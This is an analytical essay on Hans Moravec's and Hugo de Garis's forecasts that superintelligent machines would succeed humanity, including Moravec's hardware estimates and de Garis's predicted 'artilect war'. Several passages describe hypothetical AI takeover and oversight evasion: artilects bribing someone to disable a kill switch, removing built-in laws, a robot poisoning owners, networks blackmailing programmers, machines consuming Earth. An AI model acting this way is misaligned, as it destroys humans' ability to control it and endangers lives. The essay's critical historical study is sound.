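# Hugo de Garis and Hans Moravec on machines as humanity's successors

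## Moravec's scenario: robots as humanity's children

Hans Moravec and Hugo de Garis both spent their careers trying to build thinking machines, and both came to expect machines to replace humans as the most capable and dominant beings. Moravec, who was born in Austria in 1948 and grew up in Canada, built robots that find their own way around, first at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He set out his forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999). De Garis worked on artificial brains made of neural circuits whose wiring he evolved through variation and selection instead of designing it by hand. He wrote about the consequences in papers from 1989 onward and in *The Artilect War* (2005). By 2001, when he released an early version of the book, he headed the Brain Builder Group at Utah State University.

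De Garis and Moravec both asked what would become of humanity once machines could do everything better than people. De Garis expected people to fight a war over whether to build such machines. Moravec thought robots would inherit the world from humans roughly as children inherit it from their parents, and he called them "mind children".

### The brain as a hardware target

Moravec's forecast grew out of work on a very slow robot. He told the writer Charles Platt, for Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), that by 1979 his Stanford machine could reach its goal three times out of four but needed five hours to travel 90 feet. The laboratory's computer took hours to match the views from two cameras, and human vision does far more every tenth of a second. John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory, held that existing computers lacked only the right programs. Working on vision convinced Moravec otherwise,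 as he recalled in the preface to *Robot*, which he posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998). He thought computers needed about a million times more power.

He put a number on the shortfall by comparing a piece of the nervous system with a program that does the same job. The fullest version is in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The piece is the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A million fibres run from it into the brain, and each one reports, about ten times a second, on edges or motion in its own small patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to produce one such report. So the retina's work comes to:

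1,000,000 fibres × 10 reports per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second

The retina's processing is equivalent to 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer uses about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue's chess playing was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two figures agree. The check is weak because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth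 would have sounded just as plausible.

Moravec's last step was to estimate when computers would be powerful enough. He reasoned that a machine with a humanlike mind would make economic sense only when its computer cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. AI programs in 1998 ran on about 500 MIPS, so capacity had to grow 200,000-fold, which would take between 17 and 18 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, that would take about 26 years, until 2024. Moravec wrote that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s and reach the home before 2030.

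Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is rough. In *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, he started from the same retina but multiplied by only 10,000, a compromise between the brain having 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. By 1998 he was using the volume ratio, which raised his estimate of the computing power needed tenfold. But if computers double in power every year, being wrong by a factor of 100 moves the date by less than seven years. The forecast depends much more on the price curve holding, and on the idea that once the hardware exists the software will follow.

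Moravec argued from history that the software would improve as computers became more powerful. From 1960 to 1990, he said, most AI researchers had only about 1 MIPS of computing power, and the field made little progress. After 1990 the power available to them doubled yearly, and machines began to read text, recognize speech and drive across the country. In a published exchange with Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked why, if progress follows the computing power of the typical researcher, we should not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. Moravec wrote in the same exchange that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as fast hardware, which is why he wanted robots to acquire it in stages. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 magazine article, he wrote that it would count against his view if robots still could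 not manage some particular animal or human skill after their computers had matched the power of the whole brain.

### Four generations of robots

The stages may seem to be in reverse order, with movement first and reasoning last. Moravec explained this order by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and have become superb at it, while abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old and humans do it badly. So a computer can match people at chess long before it can pick up the pieces as well as they do.

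Moravec expected "universal robots", general-purpose machines that would run programs for physical chores as a personal computer runs programs for data. In his May 1994 talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he predicted four generations of these robots, each lasting about ten years. Five years later he kept the same four generations but raised his estimate of the computing power each would need.

| Generation | New ability | Dates (1994) | MIPS (1994) | MIPS (1999) |
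|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, like a reptile | Moves around and handles objects under a fixed program | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Second, like a mouse | Learns from reward and punishment | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Third, like a monkey | Rehearses tasks in a simulated world | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Fourth, like a human | Reasons | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

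In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec illustrated the four generations of robots with the example of a robot that bangs its elbow while chopping beef in a cramped kitchen. The owner of a first-generation machine has to move it somewhere else or ask the manufacturer for a fix. A second-generation machine bangs its elbow many times and gradually learns to favour the other arm. A third-generation machine practises in simulation beforehand and cooks the dish correctly the first time. A fourth-generation machine can also make inferences, so when someone mentions that the bath is running, it works out that the tub will overflow and goes to turn off the tap.

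Moravec's predicted dates changed over the years. In 1978 he argued that a crash program might produce humanlike performance in as little as ten years. *Mind Children* predicted it in forty years on a $10,000 computer, and ten years later *Robot* again predicted it in forty years, but on a $1,000 computer. In *Interview with Hans Moravec*, Bertocchini (1998) asked him whether this was like fusion power, which always seems to be thirty years away. Moravec replied that the hardware date had moved closer, from 2030 in *Mind Children* to about 2025 in *Robot*, even though he had raised his estimate of the computing power needed. He said the robots would take another forty years if left to him, and perhaps less than thirty if "vigorous young developers" took over.

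The earliest dates in Moravec's schedule slipped most. In 1994 he expected the first generation of robots to start work in the decade from 2000, and in the preface to *Robot* he expected it by 2010. In a 2000 talk, *Robots: Re-Evolving Mind*, he moved it to 2020 and the mammal-like machines to 2030. Moravec (2003) wrote that robots should reach human-scale intelligence before 2050. He openly acknowledged that his main miss was the mobile household helpers he had hoped for in 1988. They had not arrived because the first commercial robots attracted few customers and the companies that made them failed.

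### From genes to machines

In *Mind Children* and again in his 1991 essay, Moravec argued that capable robots would replace people and not just serve them because humans have two kinds of heredity, DNA and culture. Culture passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and lately machines. It changes much faster than genes do, and every year more of it is stored outside human bodies. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture will no longer need people to carry it. Moravec called this a genetic takeover and wrote that human DNA would be "out of a job". He called the resulting world *postbiological*, meaning that thinking machines would carry evolution forward instead of living organisms, and described humanity there as "swept away by the tide of cultural change".

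Moravec's description of robots as humanity's children follows from the same argument. If people hand down mostly culture, a robot that starts out with human skills and values counts as a descendant, whatever its body is made of. Moravec compared the change to the move from vinyl records to compact discs and told Bertocchini that "it is the tune that matters, not the platter".

A living person could make the same move by uploading, which transfers the mind from the brain to a machine. Moravec describes it as surgery on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain and writes a program that behaves like that layer. The patient holds a button that substitutes the program for the tissue, and presses it until satisfied that nothing feels different. The surgeon then leaves the program connected, removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer. By the end the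 skull is empty and the patient's thinking happens in a computer, without even a train of thought having been lost. The surgeon connects the computer to a new body while the old one dies.

The slowness of the operation is supposed to persuade, because the patient never stops at any point and it is hard to name the moment when someone died. But in Moravec's own telling, the person who survives does not stay intact for long. Uploaded minds think a thousand times faster, adjust their own capacity for boredom, copy themselves and trade memories, until each remembers mostly other people's experiences. Brad Leithauser noticed this in *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989), his New Yorker review of *Mind Children*, and suggested that on the day man makes himself immortal he may make himself extinct. He enjoyed the book, but he thought Moravec gave too little attention to its darker implications and was unwise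 to pass over the question of whether some human activity will always be closed to machines.

### A pension for the whole species

Moravec expected robots to take people's jobs long before they took over evolution. In the 1994 talk, he predicted that people would at first move into services and amuse one another while robots ran farming and manufacturing. But money would not circulate, because service workers live on what other people earn in primary industry, and robots would not spend their earnings on amusements. Wealth would pile up with the owners of the robot companies, and he expected the majority to then vote for a change. In the United States, he thought the easy way to make that change would be to tax the robot companies, pay out the proceeds as Social Security pensions, and lower the retirement age in steps until it reached birth. In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist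 Hans Moravec*, he acknowledged that this was redistribution and said he saw no alternative, "despite my free-market reflexes".

The pensions last only as long as the companies keep paying, and by the middle of the century those companies would have no human staff and would far outthink the voters. Moravec's first safeguards are legal. Only humans vote, and although companies can own property and make contracts, they have no right to life, so a court can dissolve them. The stronger safeguard is how people design them. A company's reasoning modules may be immensely powerful, but much simpler modules decide which outcomes it wants. Moravec would write into those simpler modules an elaborate version of the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules that require the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction to protect and obey people. He thought they might include the entire body of corporate law, with human rights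 and antitrust provisions. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat. If one went wrong anyway, police clauses would oblige the others to suppress it together, and antitrust clauses would make any overgrown company divide.

Platt objected that these were new rules to deal with robots that break the old ones, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people made it, and that crafting the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. This concedes more than his tone suggests, because the comfortable retirement depends on people getting the motives right, in advance, for minds much cleverer than their own. Moravec expected those minds to find "creative interpretations of the laws" and allowed for a period of tuning.

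### Exes, and what happens to Earth

Moravec expected that some people would want more than a pension and would choose to become expandable robots. They would have none of the built-in laws, and he thought them too dangerous to have on Earth. But he also thought that a ban would drive some people to convert in secret, "with potential for very ugly confrontations" when others found out. This is about as close as he comes to de Garis's war. As a compromise, he would let anyone become an "Ex", a former human who has given up the biological body, by renouncing the vote, the pension, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, the Ex would get a severance payment big enough for a homestead in space. Moravec also used "Ex" for the space divisions of companies whose parent firms have failed.

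Exes living beyond Earth are outside human authority. They redesign themselves, exchange inventions, merge and compete. One that fails to keep up with its neighbours is "likely to be eaten", and the winner reorganizes the loser's matter, energy and useful thoughts to serve other goals. Moravec added that this might be the routine fate of humans who wait too long to leave Earth.

The competition gradually favours thinking over everything else. Moravec explained to Blair that an Ex in the crowded interior of the settled region cannot expand, so it does better to turn any idle matter into computer. The whole interior becomes what he called a cyberspace, and in his essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* every bit of it is either part of a relevant computation or storing something useful. The final expansion, which he named the "Mind Fire" in *Robot*, consumes Earth too. "I don't think humanity will last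 long under these conditions," he told Platt, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". As consolation, he suggested that the machines would take an interest in their origins and could re-create human civilization in simulation, down to the atoms.

### The calm and its critics

Moravec wrote cheerfully about this future, but he did not predict a good outcome for humans, and his scenario is peaceful only in its early stages. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that robots could "displace us from existence", and rather quickly. This alarmed him less than it did others because he regarded the robots as progeny. He thought people could create "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a while, but that the future belonged to the "wild" ones and humanity should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Humans would lose status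 even in the good decades. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) described the retired humans of *Robot* as possibly having the status of animals in a nature preserve, or of pets, and Moravec himself had called Earth a nature preserve in 1991.

Moravec did not expect people to fight the machines. When Bertocchini asked whether mankind would rather fight than quit, he answered that few people object to steadily greater wealth for steadily less labour. In his view, machines are already part of society, so a war against them would be a war against society. He also thought it too late to stop their development, since competition between individuals, companies and countries keeps them improving whatever anyone prefers.

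Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read *Robot* and was appalled. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay on the dangers of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, he quoted its passage on species that meet superior competitors. Moravec wrote that when the Panama isthmus rose and joined the Americas, mammals from the north eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that in a completely free market robots would do the same to humans, by driving the price of matter, energy and space beyond what humans could afford. Joy called this a "textbook dystopia". He quoted Moravec fairly, including the next paragraph, in which taxes support humans in style, "perhaps for a long while". Still, the marsupial comparison makes *Robot* darker than the 1994 talk, in which Moravec discussed the same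 period in terms of jobs and pensions.

Joy also rejected the family language. Robots "would in no sense be our children", he wrote. He had spent his career struggling to make software reliable, and he doubted that people could design such a future as well as they imagine. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had been harsher about the earlier book, *Mind Children*. According to Platt, he complained that it was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt reports no argument for the comparison, but presumably Weizenbaum was offended that the book treats the disappearance of humanity as progress.

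Five years before Joy wrote, Platt brought up humanity's demise with Moravec, who answered that the robots would be a continuation of humans, and would no more mean their extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. But the species survives when parents die, whereas in Moravec's scenario the species itself ends. His comparison holds only if skills and values are what make a descendant, and if the robots keep them. He argued for the second condition on the grounds that a reputation for decency is useful among immortals with long memories, and that beings unable to foresee the results of radical changes will hold on to time-tested principles. But in the 1994 talk he also said that the built-in laws would fade once machines left Earth, and that the deepest principles of the Exes would evolve by Darwinian selection, which keeps whatever survives,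 whether or not humans valued it.

Moravec was blunter in 1998, when Bertocchini asked him whether humans would have failed as a race if the world went on with nobody left to see it. He said that producing artificial offspring who transcend their makers would be "the grandest success possible", and that the tragic failure, by his standards, would be to stay as we are.

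## De Garis's scenario: a war over whether to build the successors

De Garis agreed with Moravec that building a superior successor would be magnificent. But he thought a large part of humanity would disagree strongly enough to kill over it. He called such a successor an *artilect*, short for "artificial intellect", a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. He expected the question of whether to build artilects to divide people in the 21st century, as the question of who should own capital had in the 20th, and to lead to a war that would kill billions.

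### A computer the size of an asteroid

De Garis had studied theoretical physics, and he used the physical limits of matter to work out what an artilect could be. In the 2001 manuscript of *The Artilect War*, he started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. He calculated that if the doubling continued until about 2020, a single atom would store one bit. An apple-sized object has roughly 10^24 atoms, so it could hold a trillion trillion bits.

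The next obstacle is heat. Many of the logic gates in an ordinary computer take in two bits and put out one, and the lost information leaves as heat. Circuits packed at molecular density would get so hot that they exploded. Reversible gates have as many outputs as inputs, so they lose nothing. A reversible computer runs a calculation forwards, copies the answer and then runs everything backwards to the starting point. This takes about twice as long but in principle gives off almost no heat. The circuits can then fill a solid block instead of covering a flat chip, and the block can be as large as anyone likes. De Garis took it up to the size of an asteroid, for which he counted 10^40 atoms and therefore 10^40 bits. He allowed a trillion bits to simulate one neuron and compared the result with the brain:

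10^40 bits ÷ (10^10 neurons × 10^12 bits per neuron) = 10^18 human brains

Signals in such a machine would also travel about a million times faster than in nerves. He calculates that it could do the work of a four-year doctorate in 30 seconds.

De Garis's figures are loose. He described asteroids hundreds of kilometres across, but 10^40 atoms of rock would make one only about six kilometres across. In the 2008 paper, he used 10^40 as the number of bits that a hand-held artilect could process each second. The discrepancy hardly matters to the argument, because his estimate could be ten billion times too high and one machine would still have the capacity of a hundred million brains. His use of quantum computing is harder to justify. A register of N quantum bits can be in a blend of 2^N states at once, and he concluded that an asteroid-sized quantum computer would make even his own estimates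 far too small. But measuring the register gives only one result, and quantum computers have an exponential advantage only on certain problems, such as factoring large numbers.

All of these steps concern hardware, and a machine could have the storage, speed and size they provide without being intelligent. *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001) describes speed and size as necessary for massive intelligence but not sufficient. By 2008 de Garis could point to supercomputers that nearly matched his estimate of the brain's processing rate, 10^16 bits per second, and were still far from intelligent. He relied on neuroscience for the rest. Molecular robots would map the brain's circuits, researchers would work out why some brains are cleverer than others, and engineers would extend the trend. He argued that this could work because nature already assembles molecules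 into intelligent people. That is a good reason to think a machine could equal a human, but very little evidence that one could be trillions of times more intelligent, since nobody knows how far intelligence keeps rising as a brain gets bigger.

### Evolved circuits and "moral circuits"

De Garis's reason for thinking artilects dangerous came from his laboratory work. The human brain has about a quadrillion connections, and he thought no engineer could specify that many by hand. His alternative was what he called "evolutionary engineering". A program starts with a population of random circuits, scores each one on how well it does some task, throws out the bad ones, copies the good ones with random changes, and repeats. His machine in Brussels ran tens of thousands of these trials in a few seconds to produce one module of up to about 1,000 artificial neurons, and it had room for 64,000 modules.

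Because the program looks only at the score, a circuit can grow more complicated than anything a person could design. For the same reason, the engineer has no idea how it works. De Garis wrote that one could take a finished module apart and trace its behaviour step by step, but that this would be tedious and would not help anyone design the next one. Once thousands of modules are connected, the builder can only watch what the whole thing does. (In 2001 this was still a distant worry. His team was evolving modules that could tell whether a line was moving up or down, some modules never evolved properly at all, and he had no artificial brain to show to impatient journalists.)

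An artilect would go further and run the same kind of experiment on itself. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) pointed out that any mind judges everything else by its top-level structures, so if it alters those, it has nothing left to judge the alteration by. In biology, survival settles such questions, and he suspected that artilects might have no other test. Whatever makes an artilect sympathetic to people must also be a physical structure, and these "moral circuits", as he called them, could change like any others. An artilect short of materials might then decide to get rid of the hungriest of the inferior species. De Garis therefore rejected Asimov's laws, which Moravec wanted to build into robot companies. They might suit a machine with a fixed design, but they would not reliably survive random changes to the circuits that held them. In 2001 he added that a sufficiently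 clever artilect could remove them.

Readers of his early essays suggested other safeguards, and he answered them in the manuscript. He thought a kill switch might work on an isolated machine, but people could not switch off a network that their whole economy ran on. An artilect that knew about the switch would also have a strong motive to bribe someone to disable it, perhaps with a cure for cancer. He thought it could get weapons the same way. The Terrans would object to testing artilects in the factory before sale, because the tests themselves might set off a sudden leap in intelligence that nobody could control.

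De Garis concluded that the risk of extermination could never be zero, which is hard to dispute but weak. Dog breeders have selected for temperament for thousands of years without understanding how dogs' brains work, and the results are fairly dependable. The argument from self-modification is stronger, because a dog cannot rebuild its own temperament, but we still cannot tell from it whether the danger is one in two or one in a million. De Garis allowed that the chance "may be remote". He gets from there to a war by supposing that many people will accept no risk at all when the whole species is at stake.

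### Cosmists and Terrans

De Garis called people who would stop artilects from being built, by war if necessary, *Terrans*, from the Latin for earth. *Cosmists* want artilects built even at the risk of human extinction.

The Cosmist case begins with the size of the universe. Humans live about 80 years on one planet among a trillion trillion stars, while an immortal artilect could explore and understand what humans never will. De Garis described Cosmism as a religion that a scientist could believe in. To illustrate it, he imagined an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. This spares many bacteria from being eaten, but it also means that Beethoven will never exist. De Garis thought that refusing to build artilects would be a similar tragedy. The most fanatical Cosmists would value one artilect as much as a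 trillion trillion people.

The Terran case is self-defence. If the Cosmists were about to gamble with billions of lives, the Terrans would see killing a few million Cosmists as the lesser evil. They would also viscerally fear anything so alien, including people who had added machine parts to their own brains, whom de Garis called Cyborgs. De Garis tried to argue both sides with equal passion, but admitted he had picked the names to favour the Cosmists.

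### From household robots to gigadeath

In the 2001 manuscript, the path to war begins with people buying robots that clean the house, teach the children and make conversation. Every few years they replace them with smarter models. De Garis expected brain-building to become the basis of the world economy. He also expected the armed forces of the United States and China to keep investing in it, since neither country could let the other have smarter robot soldiers. Owners then begin to notice that the gap in intelligence between themselves and their machines is closing, and to ask how smart the next model will be. Extremists sabotage the companies that make the machines, and the leading researchers need bodyguards.

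De Garis thought something would eventually go badly wrong. A household robot might poison its owners' drinks, or a network of machines might blackmail its programmers for better hardware. After one or more such incidents, frightened voters would force governments to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Some countries would resist at first. Japan, for example, might fear losing its robot industry to Korea or China. But he expected further incidents to persuade every country to accept the ban. If people could build artilects in a basement, enforcing the ban would require something close to a police state.

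The Cosmists would go underground and then leave Earth. De Garis imagined that as their leader he would found a secret colony of a few hundred people on an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order. They would test recruits with truth drugs and work on artilects and weapons at the same time, perhaps tiny self-copying machines that destroy human brains or eat all the plants. When Earth found out, it would threaten to vaporize the colony, and the colony would threaten Earth in return, creating a standoff like the nuclear one of the Cold War but with worse weapons. If deterrence failed, billions would die, an outcome de Garis called *gigadeath*. If the Terrans won, a later generation of Cosmists would try again, and he thought the cycle might repeat until the Cosmists succeeded.

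All the fighting in de Garis's scenario is between humans. He told Bayley, who interviewed him for Vice, that he rejected the "Terminator scenario" of people against machines because people would become alarmed before the machines became really smart. In his glossary, he distinguishes the artilect war from a "species dominance war", in which a biological species fights the artilects it has made. The Terrans start the artilect war to avoid a species dominance war. He gave them at least an even chance against other humans, but none against advanced artilects. The scenario depends on machine intelligence rising slowly enough for people to organize.

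De Garis admitted that the later steps were speculation, but said the details did not matter much because many routes would lead to the same war. But a forecast made of many steps is normally less likely than any one of them. If seven things must happen in turn and each has an 80% chance, the whole sequence has about a 21% chance. The other routes would have to make up the difference, and each would have to end with two sides able and willing to kill billions.

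### The death toll and the votes

De Garis supported his figure of billions of deaths with a graph that extended the 20th century's trend in political deaths to the late 21st. In 2001 he put the 20th-century total at about 200 million, from a hundred years of wars, purges and genocides. A gigadeath war that killed one billion people would kill five times as many on its own. In the 2008 paper, he raised the 20th-century total to about 300 million without explaining why.

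The graph in that paper instead shows deaths in single wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic wars, 20 million in the First World War, 50 to 100 million in the Second, and billions in the artilect war. Deaths rose between 50-fold and 100-fold in the 130 years from 1815 to 1945. At the same rate, a war in 2090 would kill between 4 billion and 17 billion people. The extrapolation does reach billions, but the upper end is more people than are likely to be alive then. It rests on three points, all of them the worst wars of their time, and no war since 1945 has come close to the line. At most, the graph could be used to estimate how deadly a great war would be, not whether one will happen. De Garis had already written in 1990 that a nuclear war could kill billions, so people had the means for gigadeath before anyone had built an artilect and had not used them.

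De Garis also supported his prediction with votes taken at the end of his lectures, when he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of being wiped out. He expected about 10% to say yes, but the results were around 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60. At first he wondered whether people were voting at random because the ideas were new to them, so he described the horrors of gigadeath more vividly, but the split stayed near the middle. He took this to mean that the issue would divide the world bitterly.

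The people voting had chosen to attend a brain builder's lecture and had just listened to him. Raising a hand committed them to nothing, and de Garis reported no counts. Even a worldwide vote with the same split would do little to support his forecast. He noticed that most of his listeners felt torn, as he did, and people who see the force of both sides seem unlikely to exterminate each other. He also expected the majority to side with the Terrans once the danger was real. His own 2001 story involves no even split, since every government has sided with the Terrans before the war starts and the enemy is a few hundred people on an asteroid.

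### Three versions of the war

The scenario changed considerably over two decades. In the 1990 paper, written in May 1989, de Garis called the opponents of artilects "Terras" and foresaw a bitter conflict on "a planetary and military scale", but he didn't estimate how many people would die. He hoped the problem would push countries to form a skeleton world government, which could enforce a ban. He thought another solution might be to ship the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects and "suffer the consequences", though he worried that the artilects might come back.

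By 2001 de Garis no longer thought that distance could prevent the war. The Terrans would not tolerate a Cosmist colony anywhere, and the war now began at the colony. The 2008 paper drops both the colony and the ban. In this version, the Cyborgs are a third camp, political parties form around the issue, and the Terrans realize that they must strike before the artilects grow too strong. In 1990 a world government might have prevented the conflict, but here the Terrans seize it in a coup and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists have anticipated the attack and fight back.

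Between 2001 and 2008, de Garis kept his prediction of billions of dead but changed nearly everything leading up to it. It looks as though he had settled on the ending and kept looking for a way to reach it, although the changes could also be read as support for his claim that many routes lead to the same war. He also moved his date for the public debate. In 2001 he expected intellectuals to be arguing vigorously about artilects before 2010. *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012) reports that he had since retired and expected the issue to become mainstream by 2014, with help from a Hollywood film.

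### A Cosmist who raised the alarm

De Garis was trying to build the machines he warned about. For about ten years he presented the cases for and against building artilects without choosing, until friends told him it was hypocritical to demand a choice from humanity and not make one himself. In the manuscript he made his choice, writing "publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist". In an essay of February 2001, he wrote that never seeing the birth of artilects would be a greater tragedy than the end of the human species, and that this was monstrous "in human terms". He also wrote that he wanted to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain and dreaded being the father of gigadeath. His second wife's mother had died in the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and he had nightmares about artilects killing his descendants. He thought people should have the chance to stop the Cosmists, but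 he considered it too early to stop the research because he expected brain-like computers to be very useful for the next 30 years or so.

Some people doubted that de Garis was serious. In a mailing list discussion of a forthcoming Discovery Channel documentary about the artilect war, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that de Garis and Bill Joy seemed to enjoy the television cameras and treat it all as a game. Yudkowsky, who later became famous for his own warnings about AI, thought their projections were utterly unrealistic and chosen for dramatic impact. He did not say which steps were wrong, but he had a point about the drama, because de Garis says in the manuscript that he painted the two camps in black and white "for dramatic effect".

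In the same discussion, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher in computational neuroscience, objected that de Garis was exaggerating and might be making the conflict worse by setting it up in advance "in a very cartoonish manner", though he gave him credit for trying to think ahead. Bryan Moss, who quoted Sandberg's message in *Re: Hugo de Garis* (2000), thought even this was too generous. It disturbed him that anyone would put a more capable intelligence in the same category as a nuclear weapon, and he asked when another person's abilities ever become a legitimate threat. De Garis would presumably answer that no person is a trillion times more capable than another. Sandberg's worry is harder to dismiss because de Garis shared it. De Garis wrote that labels have power, and that he felt a shiver when he thought of how Rousseau's and Marx's ideas had ended in wars. He replied "You are one of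 the first Terrans!" when someone told him that he deserved to be killed if he persisted.

At the end of the manuscript, de Garis responded to a friendly correspondent who had warned him that too many horror stories might turn the public against AI and get his own research banned. He called this good advice and said he would watch public opinion and "perhaps" tone things down if it became too negative. His reply did not address whether the forecast was exaggerated. The philosopher Peter Singer, whom he had tried to interest in writing a book on artilect ethics, told him he could not decide whether de Garis was a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time".

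The charge of hypocrisy upset him more. The Crypt Newsletter had called him a "technoquack" and mocked him for seeking a Hollywood agent while predicting the end of humanity. He replied that he was a Cosmist and did want artilects built, but that the people who see a danger first have a duty to tell everyone else. He did not believe that brain-building would stop if he quit. He admitted that raising the alarm might bring the war on sooner, but thought humanity more likely to survive a war among humans than an attack by artilects. He then asked himself whether he would carry on if he knew for certain that billions of people would die as a result. He wrote that part of him would push ahead and part of him found the idea totally repulsive, and he supposed he would have to learn to live with that.

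## What de Garis took from Moravec

De Garis published his first article on artilects within about a year of *Mind Children*. Like Moravec, he expected growing computer power to produce machines far beyond humans, saw this as the next step of evolution, and thought the machines would leave Earth. He may not have got all these ideas from Moravec. He doesn't credit Moravec with any of them in the 1990 paper, in the chapters of the 2001 manuscript that make his case, or in the 2008 paper, and most of what the two men share is older than either of them.

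### The citation record

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) came out when de Garis was a doctoral student in Brussels. De Garis's *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), which called for a world conference on the "artilect debate", appeared in AI Magazine in June 1989. By May he had already written the paper that was published in 1990. Its references include the magazine article, so he had apparently worked out most of the scenario by then. He had time to read *Mind Children* first, though not much. He could also have met the ideas before the book came out, since Moravec had been making forecasts since the 1970s.

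De Garis did not cite Moravec in his 1990 paper, where he had most reason to acknowledge any debt to him. He wanted to persuade philosophers that artilects were more than science fiction, and he told them that a growing number of AI specialists took the idea seriously. To support this he cited only Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, and David Waltz of the computer company Thinking Machines, besides himself. Moravec would have been an ideal third, since he was a roboticist at a leading university and had just published a book on the subject, *Mind Children*. But he appears neither among the ten references in the version de Garis posted online nor among the fifteen in the journal version. De Garis needed specialists to cite, so the simplest explanation is that he had not read *Mind Children* by May 1989, rather than that he left Moravec out to hide a debt.

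Moravec's absence from the later texts is weaker evidence. The 2001 manuscript has no bibliography, and de Garis names hardly any living forecasters in it. He mentions "a growing number of researchers and professors" who predict massive artificial intelligence in books and the media, and colleagues who expect a "singularity", a sudden runaway growth in machine intelligence, but he names none of them. He does name Moore, and Landauer, whose work on heat in computers he relied on. He also names Asimov, to disagree with him, and the astronomer Carl Sagan, whose television series and film he took as a model for reaching the public. The 2008 paper's only reference is to de Garis's own book. He mentions the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil in the paper, but only because he and Kurzweil had argued on a BBC programme.

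By 2001 de Garis had almost certainly heard of Moravec. *Mind Children* was out in German, Spanish, Japanese, French and Portuguese by 1992, the year de Garis moved from Belgium to Japan, and in 2001 he was publishing essays on Kurzweil's website. He also answered an argument that sounds a lot like Moravec's. He imagined a reader objecting that very smart artilects would recognize humans as their parents and treat them well, and replied that this might happen but nobody could be certain of it. He may have had Moravec in mind, or just the people who wrote to him. These texts cannot establish that de Garis drew on Moravec, but one clear acknowledgement in his many other writings and interviews would.

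### Where the shared ideas could have come from

The British mathematician I. J. Good is a more likely source. In 1965 Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than itself, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. De Garis put "the Ultra Intelligent Machine" in the subtitle of the 1990 paper and reasoned in the same way. He argued that the smarter an artilect is, the better and faster it redesigns itself, until it reaches a take-off point beyond which humans look to it as mice look to us. He did not cite Good either, but he used Good's term and argument, and none of the terms Moravec coined. He may have picked up Good's term from Christopher Evans's popular book *The Mighty Micro* (1979), which discusses ultra-intelligent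 machines and is on de Garis's reference list.

**Computing power.** The central claims of *Mind Children* are not very distinctive. In a review, the blogger ^z, in *MindChildren*, begins a summary of them with the claims that machinery can do whatever minds can do, and that hardware will keep improving until human-level computing power is cheap. Almost anyone who expects artificial intelligence soon has to believe something similar. The two men's calculations look quite different. Moravec scaled up from the retina and asked when a $1,000 computer would match the brain. In 2008 de Garis got his figure for the brain by counting connections between neurons:

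10^11 neurons × 10^4 connections per neuron × 10 bits per second = 10^16 bits per second

De Garis was more interested in how far physics would let machines exceed this figure than in when they would reach it. In the 2001 manuscript he extended his reasoning to parts smaller than atoms, describing a machine made of quarks that he called a "femtolect". Its parts would be a million times smaller than molecules, so signals between them would arrive a million times sooner, and about 10^18 times as many parts would fit in the same space. Multiplying the two, he calculated that a femtolect would process 10^24 times as much information as an artilect of the same volume. He extrapolated as a physicist would, without obviously drawing on Moravec's price curves.

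The 1990 paper doesn't mention Moore's law. De Garis based his optimism there on recent research into neural networks and on general progress in electronics. Moore's law is prominent in his writing by 2001, but by then it was common knowledge, since Moore had published the trend in 1965. De Garis sounds most like Moravec at the start of his 2001 essay on building gods. He calculated there that machine intelligence is evolving a million times faster than human intelligence, because chips double their performance in about a year and the human brain took a million years to double its capacity. Moravec also measured robots against the evolution of animals, but the comparison isn't hard to think of, and de Garis presented it as a consequence of Moore's law.

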